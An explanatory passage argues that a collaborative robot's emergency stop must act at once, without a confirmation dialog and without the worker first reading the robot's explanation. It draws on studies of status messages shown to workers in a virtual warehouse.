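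### Why an emergency stop cannot wait for an explanation

An emergency stop must work even if nobody reads, hears or understands a message, because the worker may have only a second or two, may not be looking at the screen, or may not speak its language. In the virtual warehouse, the robot had already stopped, but Glawe and colleagues still could not rule out that some participants had overlooked the information or read it carelessly.

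The message can also be wrong. Biton and colleagues gave people late and contradictory status information because such faults occur in industry. A damaged sensor or a software error could make a robot move dangerously while reporting that everything is normal. If the worker has to weigh the message before pressing the button, the explanation becomes another part of the safety system that can fail.

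For the same reason, the button should not open a window that asks for confirmation or displays the robot's reasons first. A worker can lose a hand if the stop is delayed, which is far worse than the production usually lost to a needless stop. The robot's automatic safety functions, such as slowing down when a person comes close, should not depend on the worker's response to a message, and neither should freeing someone trapped by the arm.

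Explanations can still reduce needless stops if they come early enough. A worker who knows that the robot is about to reach across the table for a dropped part is less likely to be startled when it does. If the worker presses the stop button anyway, the robot has to stop, and they can discuss whether the stop was necessary once the arm is still.
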